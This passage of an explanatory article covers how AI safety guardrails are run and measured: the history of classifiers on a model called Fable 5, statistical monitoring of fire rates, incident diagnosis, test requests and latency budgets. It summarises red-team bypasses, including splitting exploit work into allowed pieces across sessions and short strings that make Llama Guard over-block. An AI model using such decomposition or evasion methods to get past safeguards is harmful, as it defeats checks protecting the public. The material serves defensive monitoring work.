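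Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to be cut off in an underhand way from using leading models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others worried that researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model, since a poor answer might be deliberate.

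Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible, with a fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests with very few false positives. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

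The reasoning is plausible, because attackers learn from every block they see. But legitimate users learn from blocks too, and if they don't know a request was blocked, they can't reword it, appeal the block or report it. The claim of very few false positives would have been almost impossible for anyone outside Anthropic to check.

### The bypass report and the July classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

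Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Outsiders with access to the report could check this by running the same prompts on other models.

Anthropic still trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

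If Anthropic's account is right, this looks like a poor trade under the cost rule. Blocking something that a much weaker model can do prevents little harm and inconveniences programmers every day. The calculation changes if C_miss includes the consequences for Anthropic. One reported bypass had just left the company without its best public model for nearly three weeks, and a second could have done the same.

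### The August and September updates

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the list of allowed and forbidden content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results or symptoms would get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5.

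Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. The 85% figure doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. It is also unclear what the figure counts, because the August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks, while a later one applies it to fires on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine.

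Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, but elsewhere describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a new policy that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The guardrail should now allow some requests that it used to fire on correctly, so the fire rate would have fallen even if the classifier were no more accurate.

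Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides better evidence. The company took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Defensive work was also benign under the old policy, so this looks like a real fall in false positives.

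The system card reports that the new classifiers "fully saturate" a test set of harmful cybersecurity examples, but this doesn't give a miss rate for live traffic. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per task. This result is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that protection didn't get much weaker as false positives fell, at least against that attacker.

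Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found a weakness that no threshold on single requests would fix. They split attacks into pieces that the policy allows, such as fixes and explanations of known flaws, and never showed the model the overall goal. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. Even so, to stop this method, a classifier would have to block the harmless-looking pieces or look for patterns across conversations.

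Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and false positives remain a problem. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Some wrongly blocked users also pay, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers block before any answer appears. It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic says it chose these categories because they have the lowest false positive rates, but it gives no figures.

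Anthropic's announcements from June to September don't include the miss rate before and after any of these changes, the share of fallbacks that were correct, or the number of harmful requests the safety margin caught that a narrower one would have missed. Without that last number, no one can show from public evidence whether the margin was too wide. Anthropic could provide much of this missing information by running the June, July, August and September classifiers on the same labelled requests, including recent jailbreaks, and publishing the recall and false positive rate of each.

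## Finding out why the fire rate changed

If the example guardrail lost half its recall overnight, another 450 harmful requests a day would get through, but its fire rate would fall only from 0.29% to 0.245%.

### What a change can mean

The dip is small because more than two thirds of the example's fires are false positives, which don't depend on recall. The identity that links the fire rate to prevalence, recall and the false positive rate gives the size of each possible change:

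| What changes | Fires a day | Fire rate | Correct fires | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,898 | 0.290% | 900 | 1,998 | 100 |
| Harmful traffic doubles | 3,796 | 0.380% | 1,800 | 1,996 | 200 |
| False positive rate doubles | 4,896 | 0.490% | 900 | 3,996 | 100 |
| Recall halves | 2,448 | 0.245% | 450 | 1,998 | 550 |
| Harmful traffic halves | 2,449 | 0.245% | 450 | 1,999 | 50 |
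| Recall halves and the false positive rate rises to 0.245% | 2,898 | 0.290% | 450 | 2,448 | 550 |

In the last row, the guardrail now misses more harmful content and flags more harmless content, but the fire rate hasn't changed. A guardrail that caught nothing harmful would still fire 1,998 times a day.

The worst mistake is to confuse halved recall, which is a serious failure, with halved misuse, which is good news. Their fire rates differ by only one fire a day. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends alerts for both rises and falls in the block rate, because a fall may mean that the guardrail has started to miss things it should block.

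### Telling a change from ordinary variation

The example guardrail averages 121 fires an hour. If fires are independent and traffic is steady, the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A control chart raises an alarm when a count falls more than three standard deviations from the average:

**control limits = average count ± 3 × √(average count)**

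In the example, the limits are about 88 and 154. An hour will fall outside them by chance about once every 370 hours, or 15 days. An operator who keeps 50 of these charts, say one for each rule in each language, should expect about three false alarms a day.

The average has to scale with traffic. In a quiet hour with 10,000 requests, the example guardrail would fire about 29 times, and the limits would be 13 and 45. Keeping the daytime limits would trigger an alarm every night.

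Real counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Retries are one reason. If each blocked user triggers the guardrail three times within the hour, the variance is three times the mean, and the limits around an average of 121 widen to 64 and 178. The underlying rate also changes, because people ask different things on a Sunday or after news of a big hack. Operators can measure this variation by comparing each hour with the same hour in past weeks when nothing went wrong.

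Overdispersion matters even more for daily counts. The Poisson formula gives daily limits of 2,737 and 3,059, so a guardrail that lost half its recall would stand out immediately, with 2,448 fires. If the daily count also varies by 10% for ordinary reasons, the standard deviation rises from 54 to 295 and the limits widen to 2,014 and 3,782. A guardrail with half its recall would then stay inside the limits on about 24 days out of 25, and one that caught nothing would stay inside them on about half of all days.

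### Catching small shifts and slow drift

Two standard charts accumulate evidence over several days. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent counts more weight than old ones:

**new average = 0.2 × today's count + 0.8 × yesterday's average**

Averaging removes much of the noise, so with a weight of 0.2 the limits can be one standard deviation from the expected count instead of three. In the example, they are 2,603 and 3,193.

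A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up shortfalls. To catch a fall in the count, the operator calculates:

**new total = yesterday's total + expected count − allowance − today's count**

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance, commonly half a standard deviation (here 147), keeps ordinary low days from building up. The alarm goes off when the total passes five standard deviations (here 1,474). A second chart with the signs reversed detects rises.

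Suppose recall halves, and the next five days bring these counts:

| Day | Fires | EWMA (alarm below 2,603) | CUSUM (alarm above 1,474) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,480 | 2,814 | 271 |
| 2 | 2,395 | 2,731 | 627 |
| 3 | 2,510 | 2,686 | 868 |
| 4 | 2,430 | 2,635 | 1,189 |
| 5 | 2,425 | 2,593 | 1,515 |

Both charts raise an alarm on the fifth day, though every count is well inside the three-sigma limits. A chart with only those limits would take about 24 days on average to raise one. If days are independent, the pair of CUSUM charts raises a false alarm about once in 15 months. False alarms will be more common in practice because a news story can raise the count for a week, so the operator should test the settings on past data first.

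None of this works if the expected count drifts along with the guardrail. Suppose the false positive rate rises by 2% of its value each week, perhaps because users keep picking up new slang. Over a year, it grows from 0.2% to 0.56%. But each week's false positives are only about 5% above the average of the previous four weeks, so an operator who recalculates the expected count from those four weeks may never get an alarm. The expected count should come from a fixed period and change only after someone has found out why the actual count changed.

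### Common causes and the traces they leave

The fire rate often changes because of something outside the guardrail. Most causes leave evidence in the log or create a mismatch between the log and other records.

| Cause | Usual effect on the fire rate | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| New main model version or system prompt | Either direction | The output check's rate moves at the release, while the input check's rate may stay the same |
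| Changed template or retrieval source | Often up | Only routes that use it change, and the flagged texts share a passage |
| Product launch or new user group | Either direction | The mix of traffic changes, while rates within existing groups hold steady |
| Attack campaign | Up, if the guardrail recognises the attack | Similar prompts, often from new accounts, set off one or two rules |
| Client retry loop | Up | One client version sends identical prompts at regular intervals |
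| New guardrail version | Either direction | Many groups change at once |
| Cut-off inputs | Often down | Many inputs have exactly the maximum length |
| Timeouts | Down if unchecked requests pass, up if refusals count as fires | Coverage falls and errors rise |
| Broken logging | Down, sometimes to zero | The log has fewer records than the service has requests, but users still see blocks |

Cut-off inputs are an easily overlooked cause of a falling fire rate. Suppose a guardrail reads only the first 4,096 tokens of its input, and a developer adds a long company document in front of every user's message. The guardrail may never reach the message, so its fire rate falls even though its code hasn't changed.

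If another company hosts the guardrail, a new version may not appear in the operator's release history. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* points out that providers update hosted checks on their own schedule, so a team can waste time investigating its own prompt templates. Operators should record the version number if the provider returns one. If it doesn't, rerunning a fixed set of test requests can reveal the update.

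Timeouts can cause a spike as well as a dip. The same post describes services that refuse a request when the guardrail times out. If 1% of the requests in the example timed out and each refusal was logged as a fire, the fire rate would rise from 0.29% to 1.29%.

An attacker can also raise the false positive rate. The post cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, block over 97% of the requests containing them. Someone who inserted one into a shared template could block nearly every user without sending a harmful request.

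The fire rate can also change because a different share of actions reaches the guardrail. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts what it can access, and a separate agent reviews any action that would go outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7, a fire rate of about 1% of reviewed actions. If a stricter sandbox sent another 720 routine actions to the reviewer and it approved them all, the rate would fall to about 0.5%, even though the reviewer was just as strict. OpenAI tracks the share of actions that need review alongside approvals, rejections, delay, user overrides and the most often flagged commands.

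### Two changes that caused false positives

One well-documented production case involves a bot classifier rather than a language model guardrail. The internet company Cloudflare scores requests by whether they seem to come from software, and its customers can block traffic by score. At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the classifier's configuration file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past its limit of 200 input features (Cloudflare, 2025).

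The fault made the newer version of the company's software crash and return error pages. With the same fault, the older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

The engineers first suspected an attack. The errors came and went because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file. The company's status page coincidentally went down at the same time. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, three hours after customers first saw errors, when the team restored an earlier version of the file.

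Cloudflare gives no fire rates, but its account suggests two precautions for guardrails. The release history should include changes to databases and permissions, since an engineer who checked only for new classifier versions would have found nothing. Engineers should also plot the scores, since the older software gave every request the same score, which no attack would produce.

The closest case for a language model guardrail is less well documented. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post about Codex, reports that OpenAI changed the Codex reviewer's prompt in version 0.144.0 on July 9, 2026, and that the reviewer then flagged ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version on July 13, according to the post, which quotes a release note mentioning "a prompting regression". The description of the false positives is the blog's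 own and includes no rates.

The post correctly argues that no test suite can guarantee that a new prompt is an improvement, but a much weaker test would have been enough to catch this problem. If the account is accurate, a replay of a few hundred actions that users had already approved would probably have included some ordinary uploads and revealed the problem before release.

### Working out the cause

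If the example guardrail's fires jump from 121 to 204 an hour at 2 p.m., it makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes and leave human review for last.

The operator first checks coverage and the versions of the guardrail, threshold, main model and app. Here coverage is normal, and the guardrail and threshold are the same as yesterday.

The next step is to check the release history. A developer switched on a new prompt template at 1:55 p.m., so the template is the leading candidate. On a service with dozens of releases a day, timing alone is weak evidence, because some release will precede almost any spike. The evidence is stronger if the template went to only some users at first and the fire rate rose only for them.

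The operator then splits the fires by rule, client, language and account. In this case, nearly all the extra fires come from the jailbreak rule on the route with the new template. They involve thousands of accounts, more than a campaign or a retry loop usually would.

The split should show each group's fire rate and share of traffic. In the earlier example, security engineers send 1% of the harmless requests and have a 10% false positive rate, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If a product launch doubled their share to 2%, the overall fire rate would rise to 0.39%, about as much as if misuse had doubled, even though the rate within each group would be unchanged.

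Scores can reveal more than the fires alone. The table compares a normal day with two possible explanations for a rise, using the band just below the threshold where most near misses fall:

| Score | Normal day | New template raises scores | Harmful traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2,898 | 4,896 | 3,796 |
| Just below it | 9,971 | 18,000 | 10,041 |
| Lower | 987,131 | 977,104 | 986,163 |

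The template raises the scores of many harmless requests, so the number of requests just below the threshold also rises. Extra misuse adds mostly high scores, so it barely changes that number.

A general test for a change in distribution, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is less useful here. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with a million requests on each day, a gap of 0.19 percentage points is statistically significant. A harmless shift among the lowest scores could easily exceed that, while a doubled false positive rate moves only 0.2% of requests across the threshold. Operators should instead check how much the score bands near the threshold have changed.

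If the template is still the suspect, the operator can replay requests through both versions:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's requests | 0.29% | 0.49% |
| Today's requests | 0.29% | 0.49% |

The fire rate depends on the template and not on which day's requests go through it, so the template caused the rise. If a change in traffic had caused it, the rate would differ between the two rows but not between the two columns.

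Replay requires the text of old requests, which some services delete quickly. Replaying an output check also requires generating new responses if the main model has changed. A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so the operator should run the old set-up twice to see how much its verdicts vary.

The last step is to label a fresh sample of fires. In this incident, precision has fallen from 31% to about 18%. At that precision, about 900 of the day's 4,896 fires are correct, the same as before, so the extra fires are false positives. Precision would also be 18% if recall had halved and there had been 2,448 fires, but then only about 450 would be correct. Operators therefore need both the fire count and the precision to tell these cases apart.

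### Watching the error rate continuously

An operator who labels a few fires every day can detect a rise in mistakes without waiting for the fire rate to change. Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method does this with a limit on false alarms, combining human labels with those from an automated grader. It uses the last 60 rounds of labels to adjust how much it relies on the grader.

The researchers tested the alarm on a small language model that answered benchmark questions. Each round had one question with a true label and 15 with only a grader's label. From round 200, they switched to questions that a larger model had got wrong. The small model's average error rate passed the allowed level at round 280, and the alarm went off at about round 500. When they used only the true labels, it went off at about round 530.

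For a team that labels 50 fires a day, the alarm would come six days after the problem began, and using the grader would have saved less than a day. A better grader saves more time, with the average alarm coming at round 450 for GPT-4.1 and round 509 for a small open model. An image classification test gave a similar result, with alarms at about round 760 instead of 800. An older method without true labels never raised an alarm in that test.

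These experiments used simulated changes and did not test live traffic or a guardrail. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay real alarms.

The method is much less suited to misses, because a few random labels on passed requests would rarely turn one up.

### Sending known-bad test requests

Labelling fires also doesn't show whether recall or misuse has halved, because either change leaves 450 correct fires a day. The quickest way to find out is to test the guardrail on requests it should catch.

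Suppose the operator sends the example guardrail the same 200 harmful requests every day, and it normally catches 180. If recall on such requests halves, it will catch only 90, whereas if misuse halves, it will still catch 180. A classifier that always gives the same score to the same text should catch the same 180 each day, so even a drop to 175 would mean that something had changed, though a change that small would not show in the fire rate.

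The set should include easy and hard requests. A miss on an easy one usually means something is broken, such as a route that skips the guardrail. Requests that score just above the threshold are more sensitive to small changes in the classifier. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are also useful. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* suggests medical questions, security lessons and fiction, and recommends replaying them whenever the guardrail changes.

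Test requests should take the same path as a user's, and the operator should check the final action as well as the verdict. A direct call to the classifier would miss a route that someone forgot to connect to the guardrail, or a bug that delivers a flagged answer anyway. The operator should mark test requests in the log, because 180 extra fires would raise the example's count by 6%. The marker mustn't reach the guardrail, because it could affect the result.

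A perfect score on any fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the guardrail will catch new wordings. If developers train the guardrail on the test requests, it may keep catching them even as it gets worse at everything else.

### When nothing fires

Tests matter most for guardrails that rarely fire. On the example service, an hour without a fire would clearly indicate a problem. But a rule that normally fires once a week has about a 1 in 50 chance of a silent month even when it works, and someone with 50 such rules would see at least one silent rule in most months.

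Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a detector that raised no alerts. It checks the output of an AI agent system run by one person for errors that the system has turned into convincing text, such as a news analysis invented from an error page. Five fixed rules check each text, and a language model judges anything they flag. The detector isn't a safety guardrail, but the measurement problem is the same.

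Wu set the conditions for switching from shadow mode to live alerts before looking at the shadow data, and the rules for analysing the live period before reading its results. The detector never fired in the 12 recorded days, so precision was zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined. Without the advance rules, the lack of false positives would have made it tempting to claim 100% precision.

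The detector may have been silent because there was nothing to catch, especially since the system's operators had fixed many of the underlying problems by then, or because it couldn't catch what was there. In offline tests, the rules caught all six past failures that they were meant to catch, and each of the six went undetected when Wu disabled the rule responsible for catching it. The rules caught none of four new kinds of failure. The silence was therefore decent evidence that the known failures hadn't come back, provided the live detector worked like the tested one, but it was no evidence about new kinds.

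Before the detector went live, Wu found that the switch from shadow mode to live alerts wasn't connected, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first live day, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the quality scores, although the reports wrongly showed that they had. The offline tests had passed throughout. Sending a known-bad text through the live system and checking the final score could have caught both faults.

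Tests can be faulty too. The detector's test suite wrote fake failures into the production records about three times a day for roughly two months. In the same system, a weekly health check passed for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one. An alert searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, and its test passed because the test input contained that made-up phrase. Test requests should therefore come from real incidents where possible, and operators should occasionally switch off a rule in a copy of the live system to confirm that its test fails.

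## Measuring the delay that guardrails add

A guardrail that blocks requests can't deliver its verdicts late, as Wu's detector did, so it makes the user wait for them.

### Which delays users notice

In a chat service, the most noticeable delay is usually the time to first token, the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. An input check that must finish before the model starts adds its whole delay to that wait.

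The effect of an output check depends on how the service delivers the answer. Suppose the main model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, and an output check takes 100 milliseconds. For a 500-token answer, the user would wait this long:

| Delivery | First text appears after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| No output check | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
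| Check the whole answer, then show it | 10.6 s | 10.6 s |
| Check and release 50 tokens at a time | 1.6 s | 10.6 s |
| Show text at once and check it alongside | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |

The same check can delay the first text by ten seconds, one second or not at all, depending on how much text is held back for checking. With no delay, the user may read harmful text before the check stops it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each chunk until the scan finishes, and an asynchronous alternative. Microsoft has announced an asynchronous filter for its Azure service that returns text immediately.

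How much text gets out before the check finishes depends on how fast the check is compared with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time per guardrail decision by the time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. In its tests, a small Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds per token and a large one took 99.2. A 30-millisecond check would keep up with the large model but fall about three tokens behind the small one.

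Some streaming checks slow down every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes one that raised the time to first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt. It added 1.2 seconds, or 12%, to a 512-token answer. Someone reading along would probably not notice, because the text still arrived at about 48 tokens a second, but a program that needs the complete answer before continuing would wait 1.2 seconds longer.

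### Timing the guardrail apart from the model

The app that calls the guardrail should record when each check starts and ends, because a timer inside the guardrail misses the time spent on the network and in any queue in front of it.

A component benchmark can greatly underestimate the delay on slow requests. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the steps of one version of the prompt classifier took 38 milliseconds in total, close to the end-to-end median of 41. But the end-to-end mean was 53 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326.

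Engineers can measure the delay from the guardrail's code alone by replacing the main model with a stand-in that answers instantly. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) used this method for 10,000 calls per check and included a baseline with no check. A check that searched prompts for fixed patterns averaged 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 for the baseline. The test sent one call at a time, so it couldn't show what happens when requests queue.

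The delay measurement should end when the service can act on the verdict. The guardrail in *Protect* (2025) writes a label and then an explanation, and the service acts as soon as the label is complete. For text, the label took a median of 65 milliseconds. If a guardrail reasons before it gives a verdict, the user has to wait for the reasoning too. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested two guardrails on the same 500 prompts, and the one that reasons took 0.664 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as the one that doesn't.

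### Comparing with an unguarded control

To measure a guardrail's full effect on a service's speed, the operator needs to compare the service with and without the guardrail. Timing only the checks can miss part of the effect. For instance, the main model may also slow down if it shares hardware with the guardrail.

NVIDIA ran its example chatbot both ways on 215 interactions:

| Set-up | Average delay | p95 delay |
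|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content checks on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| Plus jailbreak and topic checks | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

The increase is 58% of the original average, though the company describes it as only half a second. The p95 is the delay that 95% of requests do not exceed. The p95 figures depend on the slowest 11 or so interactions, so they are less reliable than the averages.

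The service should answer the same harmless requests with and without the guardrail, because blocked requests finish early and lower the average delay. Suppose an answer takes 2 seconds, an input check adds 0.1 seconds, and the guardrail blocks 10% of a test set. The average delay falls from 2 seconds to 1.9, even though each answered request now takes 2.1 seconds.

The control should also use the same main model as the guarded system. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a guardrail delay of 118 milliseconds at p95 for a system that serves vehicles and roadside equipment. In a separate comparison, the guarded system had a p95 of 4.10 seconds, while unguarded models ranged from 4.07 to 4.77 seconds. The differences between models were several times larger than the guardrail's delay, so the paper is right to report that delay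 separately.

On a live service, the operator could exempt a random 1% of requests from the guardrail. On the example service, that would let through about nine harmful requests a day that the guardrail would have caught. If that is unacceptable, the operator can send harmless test requests with and without the guardrail, alternating between the two so that both groups face the same load. If the time to first token has a standard deviation of one second, the operator would need about 6,300 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 50 milliseconds.

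### Why percentiles don't add

Teams usually report delays as percentiles because an average can hide slow requests. The p50, p90 and p99 are the delays that 50%, 90% and 99% of requests do not exceed. On the example service, up to 10,000 requests a day are slower than the p99.

Adding the percentiles of two checks can give a total that is too high or too low. Suppose two checks run one after the other, and each takes 20 milliseconds normally and 120 when it is slow:

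| Each check is slow on | Percentile | Sum of the two percentiles | True total if slowness is independent | True total if both are slow on the same requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of requests | p99 | 240 ms | 140 ms | 240 ms |
| 6% of requests | p90 | 40 ms | 140 ms | 40 ms |

In the second row, each check's p90 is 20 milliseconds, but at least one check is slow for 11.6% of requests, which raises the p90 of the total to 140 milliseconds. The operator should therefore record the total guardrail delay for every request and calculate percentiles from those totals. Averaging the p99s of several servers is also a mistake. Each server should report how many requests fell into each band of delay, because those counts can be added.

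Slow checks become common when a request has to pass several of them. If each of five checks exceeds 100 milliseconds on 1% of requests, and they are independent, the share of requests that meet at least one slow check is:

**1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%**

To keep that share to 1%, each check could exceed 100 milliseconds on only about 0.2% of requests. Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso illustrated this effect in *The Tail at Scale* (2013) with a request that needs answers from 100 servers. If each server is slow 1% of the time, 63% of requests are slow.

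An agent session of 50 steps, with one check per step, has about a 39% chance of including a slow check. The average delay may matter more here, because averages can be summed across steps. A check that averages 30 milliseconds adds an average of 1.5 seconds to the session.

### Queues, long prompts and remote calls

A check that is fast on its own can be slow when many requests arrive together. For a simple queue with one server, random arrivals and randomly varying processing times, the standard formula is:

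**average delay = average processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the server is busy)**

If processing takes 20 milliseconds on average, the average delay is 40 milliseconds when the server is busy half the time, 100 at 80% and 200 at 90%. The p99 delay is about 4.6 times the average delay. AI accelerators, the chips that run these models, process several requests at once, so these numbers don't apply to them, but their delays also rise as they get busier.

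Pal and colleagues measured the latency of Uber's guardrail on a single accelerator at 5 to 50 requests a second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds and the p90 between 57 and 61, well below the team's objective of 100. The p99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, crossing 100 at 30 requests a second. A team that promised 100 milliseconds at p99 would therefore need more accelerators for the same traffic than one that promised it at p90. The accelerator was never more than 65% busy, so its utilisation would have given little warning that the p99 was nearing 100 milliseconds.

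The example service averages about 12 requests a second. If its peak is three times that and the guardrail checks both inputs and outputs, the guardrail has to handle about 70 calls a second at peak. Two accelerators would each get about 35 calls a second, which is above the rate at which p99 latency crossed 100 milliseconds with Uber's hardware and prompts. Using three would lower the load to about 23 calls a second each.

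Uber's load test left out network and application delays. In the team's earlier comparison of models, the same model had a median delay of 95 milliseconds, about four times the load-test figure. The new serving design reduced delay by about 30%, which would explain only part of the gap. An operator who uses a published delay figure should therefore check how the team measured it.

The guardrail is fast largely because each call requires little work. It generates one token, and about 93% of its input is instructions and policy text shared by every request, which the server processes once and keeps in memory. If a policy update clears that memory, the next request could have about 14 times as many tokens to process, so delays are worth watching after each update.

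Delay also grows with prompt length. In *ADTGuard*'s tests, the unguarded model took 25 milliseconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt, 104 milliseconds after 1,000 tokens and 203 milliseconds after 2,048. A guardrail model that has to read the whole prompt should slow down similarly. Uber's 4,096-token cap limits the worst-case delay.

A cold start happens when a new server has to load the guardrail model before it can answer. Cold starts can take much longer than usual but be too rare to show in the p99. If they delay 200 of the example's requests by 20 seconds each, those requests are only 0.02% of the day's traffic. The operator should count these delays separately.

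Calling a model hosted by another company adds network time and time waiting in that company's queue. Pal and colleagues tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but these couldn't consistently meet the 100-millisecond requirement, so the team ran its own models.

*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* recommends running load tests with the guardrails on, because teams often give them too little capacity and they then reach their limit before the main model does. The test should send requests on a fixed schedule. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it will slow down along with the guardrail and won't show the queue that real traffic would create.

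### Deriving a latency budget

A latency budget is the maximum delay that all guardrails together may add to a request, measured at a chosen percentile. In the blog post's example, a product must return its first token within 2 seconds and its output check takes 400 milliseconds at p99, which leaves 1.6 seconds for the model.

The subtraction is a good start, but the system can still miss its latency target. If the check exceeds 400 milliseconds on 1% of requests, and the model exceeds 1.6 seconds on another 1%, up to 2% of requests could take longer than 2 seconds. The operator has to divide both the time and the allowed share of slow requests between the check and the model.

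Suppose the example service must return the first token within 1.5 seconds on 95% of requests. In the unguarded control, 96% of first tokens arrive within 1.25 seconds. That leaves the guardrails a budget of 250 milliseconds at p99, which they may exceed on 1% of requests. At worst, the model makes 4% of requests late and the guardrails another 1%, so 95% still meet the target.

This is cautious, because a slow check often falls on a request that the model answers quickly. For a closer estimate, the operator can run the guardrail in shadow mode on separate hardware, add each request's guardrail delay to its own time to first token, and see whether the p95 of the totals is below 1.5 seconds.

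The budget has to cover everything that delays the first text, including the time an output check waits for enough tokens. In the earlier example, collecting 50 tokens takes almost a second, so even an instant check would exceed a 250-millisecond budget. With the 100-millisecond check, the first chunk could have at most eight tokens, which would leave almost no time for an input check.

Uber sets its budget as a fixed fraction of the application's own delay, which gives the target of under 100 milliseconds at p90 for each call. An interaction can involve two calls. If both just met the target and their delays were independent, 19% of these interactions would include a call slower than 100 milliseconds.

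### The evidence for 50 to 200 milliseconds

Vendor guides often set a fixed limit on the delay guardrails may add. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide by Bhavsar from the software company Splunk, puts the limit at 50 to 200 milliseconds because the delay "must remain invisible to the user". The guide cites no research on how long a delay must be before users notice it.

Research supports similar numbers, but in other situations. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviews older work which found that a response within about 100 milliseconds feels instant, and that one within about a second preserves the user's train of thought. Dragging and scrolling need a response in under 200 milliseconds. These limits apply to the whole response time, while a guardrail adds to an existing wait.

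That wait is often much longer than 200 milliseconds. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports delays for Simple Chat, a tool for putting chatbots into online experiments. When the tool streamed answers, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. The p95 ranged from 0.67 to 20.3 seconds, depending on the model and set-up. A guardrail that added 200 milliseconds would lengthen the shortest median wait by 36% and the longest by 10%.

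Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot for writing or advice, with a time to first token of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Only 24% to 29% of those in the 2-second groups said they noticed a delay. The wait did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent. People rated the answers as slightly less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20.

These results suggest that an extra 200 milliseconds is unlikely to ruin a text chat, but they don't show that it is harmless. The shortest delay tested was 2 seconds, and the participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had less reason to give up than ordinary users. Small delays can matter more when people repeat an action often. Tan and colleagues cite a study of interactive charts in which an extra 500 milliseconds per action made people explore less of the data.

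Speech may need a tighter limit. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the spoken agents that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. But this experiment also compared delays of several seconds, so it can't show whether 200 milliseconds matters.

The 50-to-200-millisecond range is a reasonable engineering goal for a fast check, but the evidence doesn't show that users start to mind delays at that point. An operator can test this by adding a 200-millisecond delay for a random group of users and measuring whether fewer of them continue. Detecting a drop from 60% to 59% in the share of users who send a second message would take about 38,000 users in each group.

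### Timeouts

If a check takes too long, the service has to do something with the request. It can fail open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fail closed, which refuses it. The table shows the effect of each policy on the example service if 1% of requests time out, either at random or with harmful requests hit hardest:

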